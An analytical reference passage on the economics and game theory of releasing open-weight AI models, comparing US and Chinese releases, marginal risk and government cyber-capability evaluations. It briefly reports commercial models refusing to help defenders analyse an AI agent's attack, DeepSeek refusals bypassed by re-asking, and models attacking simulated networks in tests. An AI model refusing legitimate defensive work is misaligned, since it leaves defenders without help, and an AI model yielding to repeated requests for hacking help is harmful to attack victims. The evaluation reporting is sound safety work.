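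Downloads are also hard to attribute to a country. In data from Longpre and colleagues, models uploaded by unaffiliated individuals account for 33.8 percent of downloads, and those uploaded by international online groups account for another 23.8 percent. Many of these uploaders repackage a model that an American or Chinese company trained, so each country's share depends on whether the uploader or the original developer gets the credit. Alibaba also reports much higher figures than other sources do. It claimed more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in August 2026, while Lambert and Brand had counted 942 million by March. It also announced more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, while Hugging Face counted over 170,000 in its autumn report three months later.

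The bigger problem for the release game is that download counts mostly reflect small models, not the ones governments worry about. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, while those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). A country could keep its largest models private and lose very few downloads. In the payoff table, g refers to one model, and for a dangerous frontier model it may be much smaller than the national totals suggest.

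Download counts understate the use of large models, because most people reach them through a host. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, DeepSeek's two flagships processed up to 75.6 percent of the tokens that went to leading open models in June 2025, although Qwen had far more downloads. Developers also use large models to train popular small ones. DeepSeek trained a version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters to imitate R1, and by May 2026 that version had 24.7 million downloads, almost exactly as many as R1 itself. So g for a frontier model is well above what 1 percent of downloads would imply, but nobody has measured it.

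### A game in which the trailing side opens

In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) ask when opening a model is rational in an AI race between companies or countries. Each player has a starting position d, which measures its scientific progress, and chooses whether to open its model (a = 1) or keep it closed (a = 0). A player that opens its model gains δ from the community, through bug fixes, improvements and a reputation that helps it recruit. Its rival gains Δ by learning from the release. Each player cares only about its lead over its best rival.

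With two players, the first player's payoff is

$$u_1 = (d_1 - d_2) + (\delta_1 - \Delta_{12})\,a_1 - (\delta_2 - \Delta_{21})\,a_2$$

where $\Delta_{12}$ is what player 2 learns when player 1 opens. Player 1 controls only $a_1$, so it opens when

$$\delta_1 > \Delta_{12}.$$

It should open if the community teaches it more than the release teaches its rival. The other player's choice makes no difference.

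Suppose the leader starts at 10 and the trailing player at 7. If the trailing player opens, it gains 2 and the leader learns 0.5, since the leader already knows most of what is in the release. If the leader opens, it gains 1 and the trailing player learns 3. The table shows the leader's advantage in each case.

| | Trailing player closed | Trailing player open |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader closed** | 3 | 1.5 |
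| **Leader open** | 1 | −0.5 |

The trailing player cuts the gap by opening, whatever the leader does, and the leader always does better by staying closed. They end up at 1.5, with the trailing player open and the leader closed. That is roughly how things stood in 2026, when Chinese firms published their strong models and American firms sold theirs as a service. By the same reasoning, a Chinese firm that catches up should start to close its models. Alibaba's recent choice fits this prediction, but its cloud business explains the choice just as well.

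When there are more than two players, only the best rival matters. If a third player at 4 learns 3 from the middle player's release, it rises to 7. That is still far behind the leader, so the middle player loses nothing by helping it. Mladenovic and colleagues use this to explain why weaker players have more reason to open their models. They also warn that small errors in the numbers can change which rival is best, and therefore change the prediction.

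The model has no term for harm, so it can't be used to judge whether mutual restraint would be worthwhile. Even with such a term, a release that hurts both players equally wouldn't change their payoffs through that harm, because each payoff is the difference between the two positions. Equal harm matters only if players also care about how they do in absolute terms. If the trailing player cares as much about its own losses as about its relative position, it releases its weights when 2 − 0.5 exceeds h, so 1.5 takes the place of g. A two-player contest over only the size of a lead is zero-sum, so no agreement could make both sides better off. This is the extreme case of ψ = 1 in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, where a state values only its position relative to its rival.

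Two other assumptions limit how far the result applies to governments. Mladenovic and colleagues count only scientific progress, not cloud sales, standards or goodwill. They also assume that what a rival learns from a release doesn't depend on what is already public. In the example, the leader refuses to open its model even after the trailing player has done so. But if the trailing player's published model is nearly as good, that player may learn only 0.5 from the leader's release instead of 3. The leader would then gain more than it gave away, so it would open too.

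### Whether being first matters

The value of releasing first depends on whether developers stay with the model they started with. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists things that make switching harder, such as saved conversations, security permissions and instructions tuned to one model's behaviour. Most of these tie customers to finished services like coding assistants, though. A team that runs open weights on its own servers can often load a different model into the same software.

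The record of open models so far counts against lock-in. Lambert and Brand's data show three leaders in about eighteen months. In December 2023, 57 percent of new derivatives were built on models from the French company Mistral. Meta's Llama then took the lead and peaked at 44 percent in August 2024. Qwen has held at least 40 percent since May 2025. Although Llama had a head start, a famous owner and the most downloads, Qwen passed its download total in September 2025 and had twice as many six months later. Llama's share of hosted use fell even faster. In January 2025 it handled 37.4 percent of the tokens processed by OpenRouter's leading open models. By August, after Llama 4's disappointing reception, no Llama model was in the monthly top ten.

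Latecomers can also do well. Six months after release, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model had about twenty times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of its size had at the same age. A Xiaomi model released in December 2025 accounted for 27.2 percent of open-model tokens on OpenRouter within weeks.

Businesses that pay by the token have a financial reason to keep switching models. UBS analysts reported in June 2026 that about 60 percent of companies had limited their AI spending in some way, and that many now send easy tasks to cheap models and keep the expensive ones for hard problems (龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*). Taboga writes that the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

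Some of the evidence that developers switch models easily is weaker than it looks. Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings* reports that use of the model rose 801 percent in a week in October 2026. DeepSeek had announced that version on October 17, so the previous week's total included only two days of use. Its predecessor had topped the same ranking two weeks earlier, with 41 trillion tokens (Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*). Much of the increase probably came from existing customers moving to the new version, which if anything suggests loyalty to DeepSeek. DeepSeek had also raised its prices sharply in August without losing first place.

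The derivative data show a little stickiness. Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about 10 percent of new derivatives through early 2026, although neither had many new releases. Llama was still the parent of 13.8 percent of new Korean models in 2026. Qwen's lead has lasted longer than its predecessors' did, but Alibaba has kept publishing new models throughout. Until it pauses for a long time, nobody can tell whether developers are loyal to Qwen or just choose the newest good model.

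A country probably has to keep releasing good models to keep its developers, and releasing first probably gives it an advantage of a few months. The length of that lead affects how tempting it is to release alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sole releaser gains 1 for each month until its rival catches up, and that the model does harm of 6. If the lead lasts four months, the total gain, g, is 4, and a state does better to withhold when its rival withholds. If the lead lasts two years, g is 24, and the state does better to release. People who believe in lock-in will therefore see a prisoner's dilemma, while people who have watched Llama's decline will see an assurance game.

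If a country's lead among developers lasts only while it keeps publishing models, withholding one model does little harm, but a rule that holds back every strong model for years could lose it most of those developers.

### What investors thought each release was worth

Share prices give a rough estimate of who gains and loses. In the October 2026 paper, Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared prices around the launches of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3. The S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent each time, but different companies took the losses.

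| Change in share price | R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not listed | −35.1% |

DeepSeek claimed to have trained R1 very cheaply, and investors concluded that the world would need fewer chips. Kimi K3 was priced close to the best American models, at $15 per million output tokens, so it gave investors no similar reason to expect lower demand for chips. Taboga attributes the July losses to the arrival of another capable supplier. Z.ai and MiniMax suffered most because they sell little besides models, whereas Alibaba and Tencent also have clouds, shops and apps.

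Taboga warns against treating these numbers as the effect of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also marking down chip shares as the war between the United States and Iran flared up again. It is also unclear whether investors were reacting to open weights in July, because Moonshot didn't publish K3's weights until July 27, ten days after the period ended. They may have priced in the promised release, but they may equally have been reacting to a strong new hosted product.

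If Taboga's reading is right, some of what Moonshot won came from other Chinese companies, so China gained less than Moonshot did. America's loss is also smaller than it looks from market share. Closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 64 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026, yet the tokens they processed each week grew almost fortyfold because the whole market grew so fast. Many Chinese open models also run on chips from Nvidia, whose quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

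A smaller loss makes restraint easier to sustain. In the earlier example with h = 6, a state needed to be 56 percent sure that its rival would withhold before it would do the same. Reducing l from 2 to 0.5, with everything else unchanged, lowers that threshold to 33 percent. A government that cares mainly about staying ahead would not accept the lower l, because it would focus on the fall from 64 percent to 23 percent and ignore the fortyfold growth.

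## Whether restraint is pointless once a comparable model is public

When one state has published a model, its rival does better to publish too whenever s + l is greater than e, the extra harm from a second comparable release. People who think restraint is futile go further and set e at zero. Any gain in adoption, however small, is then reason enough to release. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A comparable model is already public.
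2. Anyone who wants to misuse the new model can use the public one instead.
3. Publishing the new model therefore adds no harm.
4. Keeping it private loses users to the public one.

If all four claims are true, withholding a model has a downside and no benefit. The claim about users is mostly right, even if the loss is smaller than market shares suggest. Whether the other three hold depends on what the public model can do, who can run it, and how easily they can misuse it.

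### Marginal risk

The argument rightly starts by comparing a release with what people could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a method for assessing this difference in risk, which it calls marginal risk. For example, an open model that gives accurate facts about a dangerous virus adds little if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

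Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An assessor names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six had shown that open models add to the risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

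Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches for security flaws. Attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image generators let people without any skill produce them, and some run on a phone.

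The low rating for security flaws dates from February 2024. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Models have improved greatly since then, so the rating doesn't automatically apply to a model released in 2026.

In the payoff table, h is the marginal risk of a first release in a world with hosted access and older tools, and e is the marginal risk of a second release in a world that already has the first. A model that would be dangerous to publish in March can therefore be nearly harmless to publish in September if a comparable one has come out in between. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their method for assessing marginal risk is not a complete basis for release decisions, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and misses dangers that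 nobody has thought of.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A firm can truthfully say that a comparable model is public only if the best open model is level with its new one, so a firm whose new model is the best in the world can't say this until open models catch up.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, on an index that combines many tests. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This standard is generous because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in just 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. The lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score. The gap on Epoch's index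 was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. The leading American laboratories also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* puts the effect of public tests at almost a factor of two. It also points to a bias in the other direction, since private testers often use Chinese models through outside hosts, which may serve degraded versions.

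The most useful measurements of dangerous abilities come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks on simulated company networks. The table compares AISI's results with other estimates.

| Ability | Open model | Months behind closed models | Source |
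|---|---|---|---|
| General index | best available each day | 4 (6 on the stricter standard) | Epoch AI |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 | AISI |
| Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 | AISI |
| Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 | AISI |
| Attack on a simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | more than 7 | AISI |

DeepSeek V4-Pro trails closed models by five months at finding a single flaw and by more than seven at breaking into a whole network, so it could be a fair substitute for a closed model at the first task and a poor one at the second. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because they come from only a few simulations. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. Barry later estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that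 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber tests. The two methods differ too much to show whether the gap has widened again. Outside hacking, open models trail by about seven months at reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

A lag of a few months can matter a great deal when closed models improve suddenly. On December 1, 2026, AISI reported results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened against attack and built without any planned way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. According to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the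 British AI minister said that nobody had expected a solution until 2027. The test had real weaknesses, since AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended.

AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy. But if open models are still six months or more behind, none of them was close to GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI released it in September. In that case, OpenAI could not have defended publishing the model's weights by saying that people already had something comparable.

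### Kimi K3 as a substitute

Kimi K3 is the best-documented case of a supposedly comparable open model. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it jointly and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

The first test, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns credit for partial progress. The second, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

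| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The leading models also achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never achieved it. K3 was therefore no substitute for an American firm's frontier model at this kind of work, even though it was among the strongest models in the world at general tasks.

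K3 also provides a test of the futility argument from Moonshot's side. GLM-5.2 was already public, and K3 scored only eight percentage points higher on ExploitBench. But K3 took over the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts, something four closed models had also done in earlier tests. Although the difference between 11 steps and 17 looks moderate, the difference between an attack that never finishes and one that sometimes does is much larger for a victim.

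Small gains in reliability add up over a long attack. Suppose a model must get 32 steps right in a row, with the same chance of success at each step. At 90 percent per step it finishes about 3 percent of the time, at 95 percent about 19 percent, and at 98 percent about 52 percent. A developer who compared two such models on individual steps would call them similar, even though the better one would complete several times as many attacks.

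UK AISI and CAISI limit their conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker can already access. They call the results preliminary and say K3's overall rating is less certain than the ratings of other models because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

### Who can get a substitute

The claim that anyone can switch to the public model treats all attackers alike. Commey's model divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can seek a substitute when a developer withholds its model. Opportunistic ones use whatever is cheap and easy. Defenders are the many organizations and software maintainers who would use the model for protection, and most have few alternatives.

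Sophisticated adversaries and defenders each have an acquisition rate, λ, the rate at which they find an adequate substitute. They might build one, steal one, buy access through an intermediary, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, or download a foreign release. The rates for separate routes add together, and the average wait is 1/λ years. If theft alone has a rate of 0.3 and foreign releases a rate of 0.5, the combined rate is 0.8 and the average wait is 15 months. Commey sets the baseline rate at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. He chose these values as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

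His Proposition 1 concerns how long each group has the capability while the developer withholds it. Later years count for less, at a discount rate ρ of 0.35 a year, and a group's discounted time with the capability is

$$A = \frac{\lambda}{\rho(\lambda + \rho)}.$$

This comes to 2.09 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, compared with 2.86 for someone who had the model from the first day. Defenders therefore lose 0.95 years when the model is withheld, while adversaries lose only 0.77. In general, adversaries do better than defenders under restriction exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

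Proposition 2 gives what a release adds for each group at a chosen date t, compared with withholding:

$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here q is how useful the model is to that group. With q equal to 1, a release adds 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.50 for defenders after one year. After three years, the adversaries' figure falls to 0.06 because they almost certainly have a substitute by then. If opportunistic attackers have no other route to the capability, λ is near zero for them, and the release adds nearly 1 however long the other groups have had it.

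Withholding a model delays nobody if anyone can already download an equivalent and run it cheaply, which supports the argument that restraint is futile. Theft by a foreign intelligence service doesn't support that argument, because withholding the model no longer delays that service but still delays everyone who can't steal it.

The comparison can also reverse if the model is more useful to adversaries than to defenders. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model. Release then adds more for adversaries (0.68) than for defenders (0.61).

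Proposition 3 gives the speed at which withholding stops being worthwhile. Let H be the yearly harm that sophisticated adversaries do with the model, and let N be the yearly net value of a release to everyone else, after subtracting casual misuse and the cost of never being able to recall the weights. If N is positive but smaller than H, Commey's threshold for the adversaries' rate can take the form

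$$\lambda^* = \rho\,\frac{H - N}{N}.$$

With H = 10 and N = 4, the threshold is 0.525, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute in under 1.9 years on average. With N = 2, they would have to find one in under about nine months. If N is negative, release is worse than control however quickly the adversaries move. (AISI's lag of four to seven months can't stand in for these waits. It measures the time between two releases, and a group may still lack the chips or staff to use a model that is public.)

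Commey also takes up the case that comes closest to the futility argument, in which a hostile state already has a substitute. Withholding then does nothing to that state, and a release with safeguards is better than controlled access when

$$\Delta b + \Delta h_D - \Delta m > \rho\,\Delta I.$$

Release is justified only if the yearly benefit to ordinary users, plus the harm that better-equipped defenders prevent, minus the added casual misuse, is at least as large as the one-time loss from an irrevocable release, converted to a yearly loss. With the baseline inputs, the benefit to users is 0.26, the added misuse 0.21 and the yearly loss 0.13, so defenders must prevent additional harm worth at least 0.08 a year. Release can therefore be unjustified even when the hostile state gains nothing from it.

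Commey's full baseline uses a more complex harm function. Of its four policies, giving selected defenders the model before everyone else scores best, at −1.067. Publishing immediately with safeguards scores −1.112, keeping the model under controlled access −1.459, and publishing with minimal restrictions −1.955. Across the 2,048 combinations of inputs in his middle set of ranges, publishing with safeguards was best most often, in 43.6 percent, followed by early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent.

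How quickly adversaries find substitutes mattered less than the futility argument suggests. The share of cases in which controlled access was best fell from 25.3 percent in the slowest quarter of substitution speeds to 12.9 percent in the fastest. That share rose from 2.5 percent in the lowest quarter of casual misuse to 38.2 percent in the highest. With the widest ranges Commey tried, safeguarded weights led controlled access by only about one percentage point. He cautions that these shares are not probabilities, so 43.6 percent is not the chance that publishing is right.

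In this model, a planner makes the choice, and a rival state would choose differently. The planner gains nothing when a developer in Jakarta switches from an American AI model to an equally good Chinese one, but both governments care about that switch. The planner also takes the acquisition rates as given. In the release game, a foreign release is one way to get a substitute, so an American release raises the acquisition rate that Beijing faces, and a Chinese release raises the rate that Washington faces. Each government can then correctly say that the other's releases have made its own restraint less useful.

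### Equal ability, unequal harm

Two public models with the same ability may not do the same harm, partly because their safeguards can differ. In Commey's baseline, casual misuse does 0.62 of harm a year if a model has no safeguards, and refusals deter 62 percent of it, which leaves 0.24. If the only public model refuses dangerous requests and a rival firm publishes an equally able one that doesn't, the harm from casual misuse rises by 0.38 a year.

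Refusals may deter far fewer people in practice. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but researchers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If the public model's safeguards are this weak, releasing a second model with none adds little misuse, which supports the argument that restraint is pointless.

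The hardware needed to run a model matters too. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together for Kimi K3, according to Commey, while OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, as much as an ordinary laptop has. If a firm published a model with K3's abilities that ran on a laptop, a test of ability would show no marginal risk. But people who could previously reach K3 only through a host, which might watch for abuse, could now run an equally capable model in private.

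AISI's cost comparison shows how quickly the price of a given ability can fall. On short hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. These are advertised model prices and leave out the attacker's time, which may be the larger expense.

Some models are also easier to adapt for a harmful purpose. The image generators that worried Kapoor and colleagues were dangerous largely because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person. But the researchers concluded that nobody could realistically recall them, because copies were everywhere and ran on ordinary devices. Withholding one more similar generator would have prevented very little. The researchers thought it more useful to take down versions tailored to produce these images.

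The futility argument also weakens the case for release, because a second model that gives attackers nothing new gives defenders and other users very little that is new. In July 2026, Hugging Face had to reconstruct what an AI agent had done inside its systems from more than 17,000 recorded actions. Commey reports that commercial frontier models refused to analyse the attack material, so the company's team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This is good evidence that at least one capable open model is valuable to defenders, but a second model of the same quality would have helped them much less. A state can still gain by publishing a second model, but mostly by attracting developers who would otherwise have used someone else's.

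### Six small releases

Comparing each new model with the last public one also creates a ratchet problem. Suppose the best public model scores 50 on some measure of dangerous ability. An American firm publishes one that scores 55, a Chinese firm answers with 60, and they keep alternating until the sixth release scores 80. Each firm can call its marginal risk small because its model scores only five points above the one before it, but together the releases raise the public level by 30 points.

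The payoffs follow the same pattern. Suppose each release is worth 1 in adoption to the state that makes it and does harm of 0.6 to both states. The releasing state gains a net 0.4 from each of its releases. The table shows the running totals.

| Release | Public score | US total | China total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, US | 55 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 2, China | 60 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3, US | 65 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
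| 4, China | 70 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 5, US | 75 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 6, China | 80 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Each release benefits the state that makes it, but both states end up worse off than if neither had published anything. This happens when the harm per release is between 0.5 and 1. If the harm is below 0.5, both states gain from the whole series, and if it is above 1, neither would make the first release.

The example assumes that harm rises smoothly. If it jumps at one capability level, for instance when a model can first complete an attack without help, then one of the six releases causes most of the harm. A firm that tested for that ability would notice the jump, so the ratchet is hardest to see when harm rises smoothly.

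Releases by Chinese firms have followed this pattern. On Epoch's general index, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 in July 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. The largest step was 3.4 points and the uncertainty around each score spans about ten, so no single release looks like a significant change, but the total rise over nine months was 5.8 points. Competition between firms is therefore enough to produce a ratchet, and a government that wanted to stop one might have to restrain several of its own companies before it dealt with its rival.

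Moonshot's policy for Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how public cyber capability can keep rising even when a company sincerely limits its releases. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It removed hacking material from the training data, and the finished model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own cyber test, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody has independently checked these figures. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, so the cyber capability available to the public rose. If "absolute frontier" includes closed models, open-weight models could match GPT-6.2 Astra without breaking the rule, and the limit would rise with each more capable closed model. Some companies' safety rules allow weaker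 safeguards once a rival has released a similar model, which could speed up this rise.

A firm can avoid the ratchet by comparing every release with the same fixed starting point. The fourth release in the example then counts as a 20-point increase instead of a five-point one.

### When the argument holds

Restraint is close to pointless when a public model matches the new one at the dangerous task and is about as cheap to run and as easy to misuse. The baseline for comparison must stay fixed, or a series of small increases in capability could each qualify. Many releases meet these conditions. For example, a firm would achieve little by withholding a general model that is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 and no cheaper to run. The best closed models don't meet the conditions, and a model that only makes an existing ability much cheaper may not either.

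Some harm from a second release is not enough to justify withholding it. With s = 1 and l = 2, as in the earlier examples, a state whose rival has published does better to hold back only if e exceeds 3. If l is 0.5 instead, the threshold falls to 1.5. A self-interested state may therefore still publish, as the futility argument predicts, even if that argument is wrong about the harm.

None of this applies to the first release of a dangerous model, because no comparable model is public yet. People sometimes extend the argument to that case by saying that someone else will publish one soon, but a shorter wait reduces the gain from releasing first as well as the harm. Suppose a rival is certain to publish one in six months, leading alone is worth 1 a month to the first releaser, and the model does harm of 1.5 a month. Releasing now brings a gain of 6 and harm of 9. If the rival is only three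 months away, the gain is 3 and the harm is still larger, at 4.5.

This arithmetic may undervalue the months of delay, since AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and a new attack does most of its damage before people have fixed the flaws it uses. The rival's release may also be uncertain. If a state publishes first because it expects its rival to do so, the rival can then truthfully argue that its own restraint would be pointless because a comparable model is already public.

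## Retaliation when a release cannot be undone

Each generation of models can count as one round of what game theorists call a repeated game. A government in the prisoner's dilemma might decide against releasing a dangerous model alone if its rival would publish one in the next round. This threat of retaliation can keep both sides restrained, but it has an unusual weakness here, because retaliation can't take back the model that provoked it.

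### Tit for tat

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another in games of 200 moves. On each move, two cooperating programs got 3 points each and two defecting programs got 1 each, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner got nothing. Tit for tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other program's last move. Axelrod published the result and ran a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again. It never outscored the program it was playing, but it had the highest total because it cooperated profitably with many partners, while the programs that tried to exploit others got stuck in long runs of mutual defection.

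In 1985 Axelrod and Robert Keohane, a scholar of international relations, applied these ideas to governments. They argued that the prospect of future rounds deters defection best when states look far ahead, the stakes stay similar from round to round, each side has reliable information about what the other did, and each side learns of changes quickly. Open-weight releases can be detected very quickly because download pages are public, but they meet the other conditions less well.

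### How much the future must count

In the prisoner's dilemma example, where a release does harm of 2, a state gets 2 by releasing alone, 0 when both withhold and −1.5 when both release. Suppose both states withhold, and each threatens to publish every later model if the other publishes once. Let δ be the weight that a state puts on the next round compared with this one, so that a payoff of 1 next round is worth δ now. All later rounds together are then worth δ/(1 − δ) times one round. Defecting brings 2 now and −1.5 in every later round, so restraint holds if

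$$2 - 1.5\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \le 0, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{2}{3.5} \approx 0.57.$$

Tit for tat requires the same weight on future payoffs. A state that defects forever against it faces the same stream of payoffs. A state that defects once and then accepts one round of punishment gets 2 followed by −4, which leaves it no better off once δ reaches 0.5. This calculation and the variations below are this reference's own illustrations and use the invented payoffs from the earlier tables.

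The minimum weight a state must give the next round is (g − h)/(g + e − s), which falls as the harm h rises. It is 0.86 at h = 1 but only 0.29 at h = 3, because greater harm reduces the temptation to release and makes mutual release more painful. Retaliation therefore works best for the models that both governments fear most.

The weight δ reflects both impatience and the chance that the game ends. Suppose a generation lasts six months, a government discounts the future by 10 percent a year, and there is a 20 percent chance in each half-year that the game ends in its present form, for instance because a firm in a third country starts publishing models just as strong. The weight is then about 0.76, which is enough. If a generation lasts a year, the weight is 0.58, which is barely enough. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar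 with Moonshot who said that its major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. China would then take longer to answer an American release with a model of its own, which would make the threat of retaliation a weaker deterrent.

American firms could retaliate faster, since they already sell hosted access to strong models that they could publish within days. But releasing a model far stronger than the one that prompted the retaliation would cause a new harm h to both countries, including the United States, because the two releases would not be comparable.

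An agreement that holds through several ordinary generations could still fail at the one that matters most. If one generation offers a lone releaser 8 instead of 2, and later ones return to normal, the required weight for that round is 0.84. If both states knew which generation would be the last, both would release in it because neither would fear retaliation. Knowing this, they would have no reason to hold back in the round before it. The same reasoning would apply to every earlier round, so the agreement would fail from the start.

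### What the defector keeps

Axelrod's best-known historical case of reciprocity is the trench warfare of the First World War, in which opposing small units avoided killing each other for long periods, against orders. Reciprocity worked there even though deaths are irreversible. One likely reason is that a unit that broke the truce gained almost nothing that lasted, and the other side could shell it the same day. Reciprocity can therefore survive irreversible harm, but it is harder to sustain when the side that defects gets a benefit that later punishment can't remove.

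A tariff brings in revenue or protection only while it is in force, and a government that lifts it ends the advantage. A published model can go on attracting developers during all the rounds in which the rival is punishing its publisher. Let k be the net gain that a defection leaves in every later round. Each punished round is then worth k − 1.5 to the defector, and the condition becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{2}{3.5 - k}.$$

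At k = 1 the required weight rises to 0.8. At k = 1.5 the lasting gain cancels the punishment, and no weight below 1 is enough. The hypothetical government above, with its weight of 0.76, would keep an agreement at k = 0 but break it at k = 1.

Peter Burns claims that the gain lasts. In Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI*, a self-published essay without full editorial review, he compares free Chinese models to dumping, the sale of exports below cost, and writes that with information goods "the effect is permanent". Governments usually respond to dumping with a duty on later shipments, but once companies have downloaded a model, there is no later shipment to tax.

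Still, a released model ages quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap between open models and the frontier could grow to nine months. On the index it quotes, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, although Chinese models were close to the frontier in many tasks a few months earlier. A recent change in the index's method had also pushed the Chinese models down a little further. Llama's collapse among developers also shows this aging. If the lasting gain halves every round, restraint becomes possible again at weights well below 1.

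| Lasting gain in the next round (k) | Required weight if the gain never fades | Required weight if it halves every round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | none below 1 | 0.71 |

Burns has a better argument for a lasting effect, based on timing. American laboratories borrowed and spent on the assumption that they could charge for scarce abilities. If prices collapse before they have earned the money back, investors may fund fewer data centres, which would make American models weaker long after the Chinese release that caused the collapse. This would make k large for a government that cares about its lead. The evidence for this effect is thin so far, since American laboratories' traffic and revenue have grown quickly.

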